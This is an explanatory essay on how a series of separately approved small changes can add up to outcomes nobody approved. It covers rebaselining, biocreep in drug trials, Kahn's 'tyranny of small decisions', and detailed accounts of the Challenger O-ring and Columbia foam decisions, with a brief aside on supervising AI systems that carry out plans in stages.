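# How Individually Approved Small Changes Add Up to Outcomes Nobody Would Have Approved

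## How small approved changes add up

Organisations often change a plan, a machine or a rule in small steps, each approved separately. Sometimes the steps add up to a result that none of the approvers would have accepted as a single proposal at the start. This happens in engineering, war, public spending and medicine. It has also begun to matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now carry out long plans while a person approves the work piece by piece. Such results are easy to explain when an approval was careless or dishonest, but harder to explain when every approval was defensible on its own.

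The original baseline is the state, plan or standard that the approvers accepted at the start. The current baseline is the state after all the changes so far. Drift, a term that does not in itself imply blame, is movement away from the original baseline that nobody chose as a whole in any single decision.

A reviewer can use a step test, which measures how far a proposed change departs from the current baseline. She can also use a cumulative test, which measures how far all the changes together, including the proposed one, depart from the original baseline.

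### Ten changes of 4%

Suppose a warehouse has a rule that the manager may raise the load on an upper floor by less than 5% at a time. He asks for a 4% increase ten times, and each request follows the rule and is approved. Because each increase applies to the load at that point, the increases compound, and the floor ends up carrying about 48% more than it did at the start (1.04^10 ≈ 1.48).

A stricter step test only slows this down, because limiting each step, however tightly, doesn't limit the total. With increases of 1%, the manager would need forty requests to reach the same total.

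If the reviewer also applies a cumulative test, with a limit of 20% above the original load, the first four increases pass, bringing the load to 17.0% above the start. The fifth would bring it to 21.7%, so the reviewer refuses it. The drawback is that the fifth request fails because it came fifth, though it may well have been the most useful of the ten and the four before it trivial. But the manager now has to choose openly between undoing an earlier increase and asking someone to raise the 20% limit and say why. A deviation budget, a fixed allowance that every approved change draws down, works on the same principle.

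A cumulative test works only if somebody keeps the original baseline. Rebaselining means replacing that baseline with the current value, which resets the measured deviation to zero. If the warehouse does this after the fourth increase and again after the eighth, the 20% limit never blocks an increase.

| Increases approved | Load above the original baseline | Measured deviation, with rebaselining after the fourth and eighth |
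|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 17.0% | 17.0%, then reset to 0 |
| 5 | 21.7% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 36.9% | 17.0%, then reset to 0 |
| 9 | 42.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 48.0% | 8.2% |

Taken to the extreme, with a reset after every change, a cumulative test simply becomes a step test.

Rebaselining is common. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed the managers of 180 projects chosen at random from 778 major federal computing projects. GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) estimates that agencies had rebaselined about 48% of such projects. Of those, 51% had been rebaselined at least twice and 11% at least four times. After rebaselining, the Coast Guard's Rescue 21 system had a projected cost increase of 184% and a delay of five years. GAO had found earlier that rebaselining in defence programmes reset measured cost growth to zero, which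 left Congress with little information for judging those programmes. Congress responded by writing an "original baseline estimate" into law, and the Defense Department must now report cost growth against both the original and the current baseline.

The same choice between baselines comes up in staged execution, where an AI system carries out an approved plan in bounded stages and needs new approval to continue or to change the plan. A supervisor who at stage six checks only what has changed since stage five is applying a step test. To apply a cumulative test, she needs the plan as it stood before stage one.

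### How defensible approvals go wrong

There seem to be at least four ways for a series of reasonable approvals to end badly. The reference point may move, so that reviewers compare each change with the wrong thing. It may be nobody's job to watch the total. The changes may interact, or together cross a threshold that none of them crosses alone. And people may conclude that the system is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. A single case can involve several of these, but it helps to distinguish them because they call for different remedies.

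A reference point can move without a formal decision to rebaseline if each reviewer compares the newest thing with the one just before it. This effect is well studied in drug testing, where it is called biocreep. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers aim to show that a new drug is at most slightly less effective than an existing one. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) explains that the difference has to be small enough to show that the new drug works too. The largest permitted difference is called the margin. If drug B passes against drug A, and drug C later passes against drug B, then C may fall short of A by more than the margin, although no trial compared the two. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* models a chain of four such trials, in which the successive treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the first standard. Such treatments pass more easily when trials are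 poorly run. If a tenth of the patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups look more alike, and the chance of a mistaken finding of non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%.

It is less clear how much of this happens in real medicine. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated each of 174 trials 10,000 times, keeping its sample size and margin. Their main scenario assumed that 69% of the new treatments entering such trials are truly worse than the ones they are meant to replace. On that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse. The trials did filter out some bad treatments: averaged over all of them, the share of worse treatments fell from 69% among those entering to 52% among those accepted. But the results depend heavily on assumptions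 about the treatments entering the trials. If only half are worse, the average share among those accepted drops to 36%.

However, GAO reviewed how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled these trials and, according to Psychiatric News, concluded that the agency had kept the potential for biocreep to a minimum and that the new drugs did beat a placebo. Biocreep is plausible in theory, and trial margins often give weak protection against it, but none of this shows that approved drugs have been getting worse. *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026) proposes what is effectively a cumulative test for migraine drugs. The margin would be based at least partly on the trials that originally compared the reference drug with a placebo, so that each new drug is judged against those first results as well as the latest product.

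The FDA is a single regulator that sees the whole series of drugs. Often no such body exists, or one exists but nobody is responsible for the total. The economist Alfred Kahn gave an early general statement of this problem in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), which reproduces passages from the essay, describes the train as slow and uncomfortable but the only reliable way into town in all weathers. People went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway could not cover its costs and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the commuters.

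Kahn blamed a mismatch in the size of the decisions. Travellers chose one trip at a time, assuming that the train would still be there when they needed it, and no single trip noticeably affected its survival. The railway had one large decision to make, whether to keep the service or end it. Kahn wrote that if a hundred customers each choose x, the market outcome is X, which equals 100x, but the same customers would not necessarily have voted for X if given the choice.

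Nobody in Ithaca was approving anything on behalf of the town, which makes it a purer case than those in which an official approves every step and has, at least in principle, the information the travellers lacked. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist William Odum (1982) applied Kahn's idea to the environment, where authorities of some kind usually do exist. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland as hundreds of small tracts were converted, and no one had planned the loss. The central question of how much marsh to keep never reached the level of government that could have answered it. Odum doubted that stronger agencies would be enough, because they get tangled in their own procedures and leave the decisions to lower levels by default.

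Adding up lost acres works roughly for marshland, because one lost acre is much like another. Other changes interact, so a running total can miss their combined effects. Odum's example is the Florida Everglades, where people made separate choices to add one more canal, one more road, one more retirement village and one more well to supply Miami. Together, these choices reduced the surface water flowing into the national park, worsened droughts and led to unnaturally hot fires. A reviewer who kept a careful list of wells and canals could still have missed the fires. When changes interact, approvers need a re-review, meaning a fresh judgment of the whole system with all the accumulated changes in view.

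Thresholds cause a similar difficulty even when the effects add up neatly. Suppose the warehouse floor gives way at 40% above its original load. Eight increases bring the load to 36.9% above the original, and nothing happens. The ninth brings it to 42.3%, and the floor collapses. The ninth request was no larger in percentage terms than the others, so a reviewer looking at it alone would have had no reason to treat it differently.

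She would also have had eight uneventful increases behind her, but a record of success is weaker evidence than it feels like. Something with a 1-in-20 chance of failing at each use will get through ten uses without failing about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). And in a drifting system, the record comes from earlier, milder states. The warehouse had good evidence about loads up to 37% above the original and none about loads 42% above it. Much of what happens to people in this position fits what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called "normalization of deviance", in which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as normal.

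### Drift and justified learning

Still, drift is not always a fault, because experience is sometimes good evidence. The people who set an original baseline usually know less than people will later. In the GAO survey, agencies gave changed requirements, objectives or scope as a reason for rebaselining in 55% of cases, and changed funding in 44%. Some projects had started from inaccurate figures. Managers held to a number that everybody knows is wrong learn little from it about how the work is going. GAO accepts that there are valid reasons for a new baseline but warns that rebaselining can also hide overruns and delays.

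Medicine has also changed its standards in this better way. In the late twentieth century, when few proven preventives for migraine existed, researchers could give some patients a placebo without much ethical difficulty. Newer drugs changed that, and in 2024 the American Headache Society concluded that doctors should consider them a first-line treatment. Lev and colleagues argue that months on a placebo have therefore become an avoidable harm in many prevention trials. Their conclusion is open to dispute, but it rests on stated evidence about what the new drugs do, which critics can check.

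A standard that moved a long way in small steps is an example of this failure only if the approvers would have refused the total change or the evidence did not justify the new standard.

It can be hard to establish that people would have refused an outcome they were never asked to approve. Kahn proposed asking each Ithaca resident how much he would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running, and comparing the answer with what he actually spent. The closure was a market failure to the extent that the pledges exceed the spending. This is a good test, but Kahn answered it by consulting his own feelings, and Odum likewise offers no survey for his belief that the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes. The evidence is much stronger when the approvers wrote down a limit at the start and the total later exceeded it.

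Whether reviewers would have refused the combined change at the start also matters less when people have learned something since, because a cautious early reviewer might have turned down a change that later tests vindicated. It then matters more what the approvers knew at each step, and whether anybody tested the new standard or they merely got used to it. GAO's list of good practices for rebaselining works reasonably well as a checklist outside computing too. It calls for stating the grounds for a new baseline, describing how to build one, validating the result, having management review it, and recording the decisions in writing. All 24 agencies in the survey had a rebaselining policy, but none fully met that list. A disaster at the end of a series doesn't establish whether the changes were well supported, because well-supported changes sometimes fail and badly supported ones can run for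 years without harm.

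## Challenger: O-ring damage accepted flight by flight, 1977–1986

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Engineers had known since 1977 that such joints did not behave as designed, and they had found heat damage to the seals after about half of the 24 earlier flights. Before each of those flights, the people responsible certified that the boosters were ready. *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, is the main record of their decisions and reproduces many of the memos, test results and hearings.

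### The joint and its two rings

Morton Thiokol of Utah built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Thiokol sent each motor by rail in segments to Florida, where crews connected them at "field joints". At each joint, a tongue around the rim of the upper segment fitted into a groove around the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap between the metal surfaces, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition, the pressure would drive the putty towards the rings and compress the air in front of it, and the air would press the primary ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the backup ring behind it would hold the gas. Another pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle.

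Thiokol had adapted the design from the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket. The Titan's joint had only one ring, but tightly fitting insulation kept most of the gas away from it. The Shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them and had to take the full pressure.

Under the original baseline, hot gas would not touch the rings. NASA's written requirements of June 1977 also called for most flight systems to be fail-safe, meaning that the Shuttle could lose a component and still end its mission safely. For the joint, this meant having a working backup ring.

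### From a surprising test to a waiver

In September 1977, engineers pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They had calculated that pressure would tighten the joint, but it opened, by as much as 0.052 inch according to a Thiokol supervisor's later recollection. The thin case wall bulged more than the stiff joint, which bent the tongue and groove apart so that they compressed the O-rings less.

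Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos warning of hot-gas leaks and catastrophic failure, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to the memos. Thiokol's engineers argued that the rings had leaked only at the end of twenty pressure cycles, which no real motor would go through. Marshall's managers sided with them, mainly because full test firings kept ending without leaks.

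*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's own history of Marshall, criticises investigators for judging these events in hindsight and ignoring the good test results. That is a reasonable defence of what the managers believed in 1979, but the test firings were weaker evidence than they looked. According to the same chapter, engineers had crawled inside the test motors after assembly and packed extra putty into the gaps, so the O-rings were better protected in the tests than in flight.

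In November 1980, five months before the Shuttle first flew, NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its complete failure could destroy the vehicle but that it had a backup. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify that the backup ring would seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure.

After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inch. This was the first in-flight departure from the original baseline. NASA cleared each flight through a four-level Flight Readiness Review, which went from the contractors to Marshall, then to the Shuttle programme's manager in Houston and finally to headquarters in Washington. Nobody mentioned the erosion at any level of the review for the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

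Further tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup ring. In December they removed the "R", which classified the joint as a single point of failure and meant it no longer met the fail-safe requirement. NASA could now either change the joint or issue a waiver, formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials said in interviews that NASA approved it so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and said people in the programme had considered the booster one of their least worrying parts.

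This was a rebaselining. NASA dropped the requirement for a backup seal in signed documents, but many of the people involved still believed in the old standard, and managers continued to count on having a backup. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the programme and took part in the decision, testified that he still expected two working seals unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall carried the old "1R" label for years.

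### A limit for the damage

Damage stayed rare until February 1984, when a flight came back with erosion in both a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had still sealed under high pressure. On this basis, Marshall recorded that erosion was no obstacle to future launches, and the standard changed from no damage to no more than 0.090 inch of erosion. Headquarters approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur.

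The engineers had a calculation and a test to support the new limit, but the predicted erosion was only about 5.5% below what a ring had survived in the laboratory, and the calculation was shaky. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman explained that the modellers assumed erosion rose with the heat of the gas to the power 0.58, an exponent they got by fitting a line to data from a similar material. Some of the measured points were twice the value of the line and some were half. For that reason alone, Feynman wrote, erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. An error of that size would turn 0.090 inch into 0.180, far more than the laboratory ring had survived.

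Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, gave the Commission a larger safety margin, a factor of about two and a half. He compared the 0.053 inch of erosion found in 1981, still the deepest in any field joint, with later tests in which a ring had sealed after losing 0.125 inch. A questioner reminded him that the flight reviews had relied on figures of 0.090 and 0.095 inch.

### How the leak check fed the problem

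Meanwhile, a leak check meant as a precaution was making the damage more common. After assembling a joint, crews pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. Because the putty could hold the air back by itself and hide a faulty primary ring, Thiokol recommended raising the pressure enough to blow through the putty, and NASA agreed. The higher pressure tested the ring more reliably, but it also left holes in the putty. In flight, these holes could focus the hot gas into jets aimed at the ring.

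The nozzle joints had anomalies on 12% of flights when crews used 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds, and 88% at 200. In the field joints, engineers found one anomaly in the first nine flights, but after the pressure there went up to 200 pounds in early 1984, more than half of the flights had at least one.

Each of the nozzle figures is based on fewer than ten flights, and NASA had switched to another manufacturer's putty in the summer of 1983, just before the first pressure increase for the nozzle. Pressure may therefore not explain the whole rise. But the case against the leak check does not depend on the statistics alone. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, had identified it as a likely cause in April 1984. Under questioning, Mulloy agreed that the check could create the holes that led to erosion and said this had concerned him.

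Anyone considering only the reliability of the leak check would rightly have approved each increase. The drawback was erosion, which managers had already decided to tolerate. The two decisions interacted much as the wells and canals did in the Everglades, although here the same small group of engineers knew about both sides of the problem.

### The warnings of 1985

On 24 January 1985, the Shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Both boosters came back damaged. Hot gas had got past a primary ring in a field joint for the first time, and the grease behind the ring had turned jet black. A backup ring also showed the effects of heat. The leak mattered more than the depth of erosion, because gas gets past a ring that has not yet sealed, and the 0.090-inch erosion limit applied only to rings that had sealed.

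Mulloy asked Thiokol for a summary of every earlier incident. In its February analysis, Thiokol acknowledged that the joint might lose its seal and gave the resolution as "accept risk". It also named low temperature as a factor and warned that the next flight might have the same trouble. Mulloy took an 18-page version to the next review at Marshall. The version that reached headquarters on 21 February was a single page. It left out temperature and described the risk as acceptable, partly because of redundancy, which NASA had officially stopped claiming more than two years earlier.

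Worse damage followed on flight 51-B in April. When engineers took apart one of its nozzle joints in June, they found that the primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inch and had never sealed. The backup ring had eroded by 0.032 inch but held. A newer version of the erosion model gave a maximum of 0.070 inch, so the primary ring's erosion was about 2.4 times that limit.

Mulloy explained that the predicted maximum assumed a working primary ring. He said the leak check on the nozzle joint, at 100 pounds per square inch, had let the putty hide a faulty ring, and that future checks would use 200. This is plausible, but it kept the model in use by treating the failure as limited to the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why an analysis that had failed for one joint should be trusted for the other. He replied that the field joints already had the stronger leak check.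 Officials at headquarters heard the leak-check explanation in July, but nobody told them how far the erosion had exceeded the prediction.

Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which it defined as a block on further launches until engineers have fixed a problem or have enough reason to conclude that it will not recur on the flight in question. Mulloy imposed the constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report such constraints to the programme manager. The Commission found in another chapter, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, that neither the programme manager nor the official in charge of Shuttle flights at headquarters knew about the constraint or its waivers when they reviewed Challenger's last flight.

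By then, engineers at Thiokol had measured how quickly the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. On 31 July one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned his vice-president that a failure like the one on 51-B could cost lives if it happened in a field joint. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members complained of delays, and one opened an October progress report with "HELP!"

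The constraint ended through a clerical mistake. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to help close long-open problems, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring reports. Russell said he had recommended this, with the joint still unrepaired, because he had been asked to. Mulloy testified that he rejected the proposal, but that staff had already recorded the problem as closed. As a result, the constraint never came up in the review for Challenger.

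### The experience base as a step test

When the Commission's chairman asked what a launch constraint meant in practice, Mulloy said that his team had to present data on whether the latest damage "is within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. This was a step test, with the experience base as the current baseline. That base included everything earlier flights had survived, so it grew whenever a Shuttle came home with a new kind of damage. Another Commission member suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flight had risen as the damage did. Mulloy agreed after confirming that the member meant the case in which the primary ring had failed to seal.

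NASA's rules encouraged this view. One official aim of the readiness review was to establish a flight's configuration, "particularly as it differs from previous missions". Engineers gave most attention to anomalies outside the existing data, so damage that had become familiar could drop out of the reports.

The drift was less simple than on the warehouse floor, where one number kept rising. In the field joints, no later flight exceeded the 0.053 inch of erosion found in 1981. But the range of problems people would accept grew, from a scorched ring to gas blowing past one and, in the nozzle joint, to a primary ring that never sealed. A running total in inches would have shown little of this, but every one of these events was a failure when judged against the original baseline.

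Thiokol compiled the whole history twice in 1985, in February for Mulloy and in August for a briefing at headquarters. The August briefing listed all the known erosion and urged faster work on a solution, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying as long as crews used the 200-pound leak check and met some conditions on assembly. The Commission thought the information was detailed enough to have required a repair before the next flight. People therefore had a running total of the damage, but they used it to describe the problem and had no rule for when to stop flying.

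Feynman objected above all to treating a flight's survival as proof of a safety margin. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 had gone only a third of the way to the ring's centre, while a ring in a test had failed only when cut all the way to the centre. Feynman argued that if a bridge is built for a certain load and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that they did not understand the joint.

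Feynman also wrote that the criteria for certifying a flight often develop "a gradually decreasing strictness", as people treat having taken a risk without failure as a reason to take it again. He considered a failure rate of 1 in 50 reasonable for mature solid rockets. Even at that rate, 24 flights with two boosters each would have about a 38% chance of no booster failure (0.98 to the 48th power).

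The shuttle's main engines were affected too. NASA seems to have first required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. It later applied the rule to single components. When some turbine blades cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds instead of half that. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Some also argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that this might be sound if cracks always grow slowly, but he thought the evidence for that was weak.

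### The launch at 31°F

The forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder than for any earlier flight. In a teleconference on the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. This recommendation was itself a step test, and applying it strictly would have stopped the launch. Standards had slipped further than Mulloy's account suggests.

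Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, gives several reasons why the recommendation failed. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and the charts were inconsistent. The engineers proposed a limit of 53°F but included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F, as well as damage from a flight at 75°F. In NASA's technical culture, engineers had to support their arguments with numbers, and these engineers had mostly observations and a strong worry. A 53°F limit would also have applied to every later launch, which was a serious matter for a programme with a tight schedule. Marshall's managers attacked the argument. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer with their engineers, returned without new data and recommended launching.

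Better use of the existing data would have made the engineers' case much stronger. The people on the call compared only the flights with damage, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F in no obvious pattern. The Commission later added the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had field-joint damage, while all four at 63°F or below did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The figures were available that evening, although hindsight makes it easier to choose this comparison.

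The joints were at about 31°F at lift-off. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives 36°F for the launch, presumably the air temperature.

### Vaughan's account of the mechanism

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine that the Commission's report made the disaster look like a story of "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind when she found records in the National Archives showing that the engineers who opposed the last launch had recommended flying year after year despite the damage. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake made by people who conformed to the rules and expectations of their workplace. Her claim that managers followed every launch rule goes too far, given what the Commission found about the unreported constraint. Other parts of her account are also disputed, but her description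 of how the group's judgment shifted fits the documents well.

Vaughan describes a repeating cycle. Engineers find damage that they did not predict and treat it as a possible sign of danger. They investigate until they have an explanation, and perhaps a correction or a limit. In the official review, they and their managers reclassify the damage as an acceptable risk. The Shuttle flies and comes back, which seems to confirm the decision, and engineers start the next assessment from that decision. Vaughan considers the first acceptance the critical one, because the group had expected no damage and then approved some. Each later decision looked minor and correct, and the participants did not see that all of them went in the same direction.

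She also argues that repeated warnings did not break the cycle because they looked less clear at the time than they do in hindsight. Some signals were mixed, because engineers corrected a fault after a damaged flight and several flights without damage then seemed to confirm the fix. Others were weak. The January 1985 damage followed three nights at about 20°F, which people at Thiokol and NASA thought unlikely to happen again in Florida, so they saw no urgency in studying the cold. By mid-1985 erosion appeared on every flight, and the signals had become routine. The group knew that the stronger leak check would cause more erosion, so they took the erosion as evidence that they understood the joint.

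Vaughan, in *System Effects*, rejects the usual explanation for why nobody further up intervened, that managers hid bad news, because the O-ring problem was widely known within NASA. She attributes the failure to "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organisation divides up work and information can conceal how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight. The upper levels of the readiness review depended on the booster group for both data and analysis. NASA's internal safety staff could not run independent tests, and its outside safety panel visited only occasionally. Each level therefore passed on the conclusions of the level below, so the four successive reviews added little independent scrutiny of the joint.

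## Columbia, and how much "normalization of deviance" explains

On 1 February 2003, seventeen years after Challenger, the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken the heat shield on the left wing. Tanks had shed foam on most earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying each time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces those decisions and applies Vaughan's term to them, so Columbia offers a chance to test her idea.

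### From "no debris" to routine maintenance

The tank needed foam because its liquid hydrogen and oxygen were so cold that ice would otherwise have formed on the outside and broken off at launch. NASA's original baseline allowed no debris to come off the critical zone of the tank, apart from normal wear from heating. The designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the Orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. Its heat shield therefore had to withstand only 0.006 foot-pounds of impact energy, about what a penny has after falling a foot.

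The first flight, in April 1981, fell far short of this standard. NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had expected so much debris. No later mission met the requirement. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 flights with usable photographs, and Orbiters came back with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles.

Unlike the O-ring damage, which had grown more varied over the years, foam damage was severe from the start. The largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-sculpted block of foam near the struts that held the Orbiter to the tank. NASA's response to the damage gradually changed. Normally, NASA recorded a serious problem as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant somebody had to fix it or show it was harmless before the next launch.

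| Date | Event | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | First known foam loss from the left bipod ramp | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without correcting the foam |
| January 1992 | Two large pieces come off another part of the tank | Launched the next flight with the anomaly still open, for the first time |
| June 1992 | Ramp foam measuring 26 by 10 inches comes off, and a tile has the largest area of damage yet | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another said it was no safety issue |
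| 1993 | Foam loss on two flights | Closed the anomalies partly because the debris was "in-family", or within experience |
| October 2002 | Ramp foam hits a booster | Recorded no anomaly |

The two labels from June 1992 had different official meanings. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that a problem posed no threat to the crew or vehicle. An "accepted risk" was a real threat that people understood, could not eliminate and thought unlikely to recur. Foam loss did not really fit either definition, because it kept recurring and engineers did not understand it. In practice, people used the two terms almost interchangeably and treated foam loss mainly as a matter of repairs between flights.

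NASA could still react when the damage suddenly got worse. After a launch in November 1997, Columbia returned with 109 gouges larger than an inch. Engineers compared this damage with that from 71 similar flights and found it well outside the usual range. Over the next nine missions, they thinned and vented the foam in the affected area, then closed the anomaly once shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board noted that this was the same as the earlier level. The step test measured damage against the current baseline, so it stopped applying once the jump was gone, even though NASA was no closer to meeting the original requirement.

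### Three launches and three requests for pictures

The last chance to stop before the accident came in the autumn of 2002. (NASA numbered flights when it planned them, and delays put STS-112 and then STS-113 ahead of STS-107, Columbia's last mission.) On 7 October, STS-112 lost a 4 by 5 by 12 inch piece of ramp foam, which gouged the insulation on one of the boosters three inches deep. The specialists who examined the launch photographs asked for the foam loss to be classified as an anomaly. Managers instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, although STS-113 was to launch in November. They later postponed the deadline until after STS-107.

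At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank project's manager argued that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk". He pointed out that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the probability of losing ramp foam was no higher or lower than before. The second point is a pure step test, because it would be true even if the probability had always been alarming. He also told the review, incorrectly, that the design had not changed.

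NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of not losing foam from the same place at 99%. It had counted only the flights since the last known loss, which left out three earlier losses. By then NASA had recorded four losses from the left ramp, and about 71 flights had pictures good enough to show one, so a fairer estimate of the chance of a loss was about 1 in 18. The Board later found two more losses in old pictures and, counting Columbia's last flight, put the rate at about 10%. NASA's head of safety objected at the review, and the participants changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". But they did not update the hazard analysis, and the flight went ahead.

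Schedule pressure probably contributed. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in under sixteen months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. STS-113 also had to bring a station crew home before they exceeded a 180-day limit. To meet the Node 2 date, managers had people work through holidays, cut back tests and accepted longer stays in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that "these little pieces of risk add up" until managers no longer know the total and are gambling.

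The readiness documents for STS-107 do not discuss the October strike, because the rules required discussion only of anomalies and staff had classified the strike as an action. As with the O-ring constraint that staff had mistakenly closed, how people recorded a problem determined whether the next reviewers heard about it.

On 17 January, the day after Columbia's launch, analysts saw on film that a large piece of debris had hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact. Over the next five days, the analysts requested military pictures of the wing in orbit once, and the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers formed to study the strike, requested them twice. On 22 January a manager asked the Defense Department to start planning for the pictures. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes, after Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked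 several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures and found none who did, but did not ask the engineers analysing the damage.

Those engineers then heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. This required a reliable damage estimate, which they couldn't make without the pictures. They had only a computer model called Crater, which its developers had checked against projectiles of up to three cubic inches, while the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the full thickness of a tile, but the engineers discounted this because the model had exaggerated the damage from small objects. On 24 January the management team heard that there might be significant tile damage but no burn-through, and nobody asked a technical question about the analysis.

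### Why the reforms after Challenger failed

After 1986, according to Vaughan, NASA replaced the managers responsible, set up records to follow anomalies over time, admitted engineers to every level of the readiness review and brought astronauts into management. The presidential commission had also asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the programmes it oversaw. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA instead set up an office without that authority, and local safety staff got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA did not centralise the funding.

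Other improvements eroded gradually. The Shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in about a decade. In 1996 NASA handed most Shuttle operations and much of the safety work to a single contractor, and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. An outside panel examined the contract that year and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, NASA commissioned a wider review, which found that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

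One of the close calls was on STS-93 in 1999. Technicians had been repairing engine injectors by plugging them with pins, and the pins had come loose 19 times without rupturing a nozzle. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) concluded that these harmless cases had made the repair seem standard. It warned against accepting risk "solely because of prior success" and gave the general warning a main heading in its summary. The reasoning offered for STS-113 two and a half years later was almost exactly what the report had warned against.

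This was partly a problem of authority, because a warning in a report does not oblige anyone to hold a launch. In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety body with the power to stop one. It proposed giving such a body a "third key", so that no Shuttle could fly without its consent. The journalist Graham Warwick reports that the Columbia Board had no confidence that the Shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years if safety depended "solely on renewed post-accident vigilance".

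Vaughan reasonably cautions against judging the reforms by Columbia alone. NASA flew 87 missions between its return to flight and Columbia's last launch, and nobody can count the accidents the reforms may have prevented.

### Shared belief or managers' failures

The commission that investigated Challenger put most of the blame on managers' poor decisions and communication. It found that NASA had made its contractor "prove that it was not safe to launch", when the contractor should have had to prove that it was safe. Vaughan objects that this left NASA with an incomplete lesson. If bad managers had been the whole cause, replacing them should have solved the problem, but their successors accepted foam much as they had accepted erosion. She recalls that after she explained this at headquarters, two administrators asked her why replacing the individuals was not the solution.

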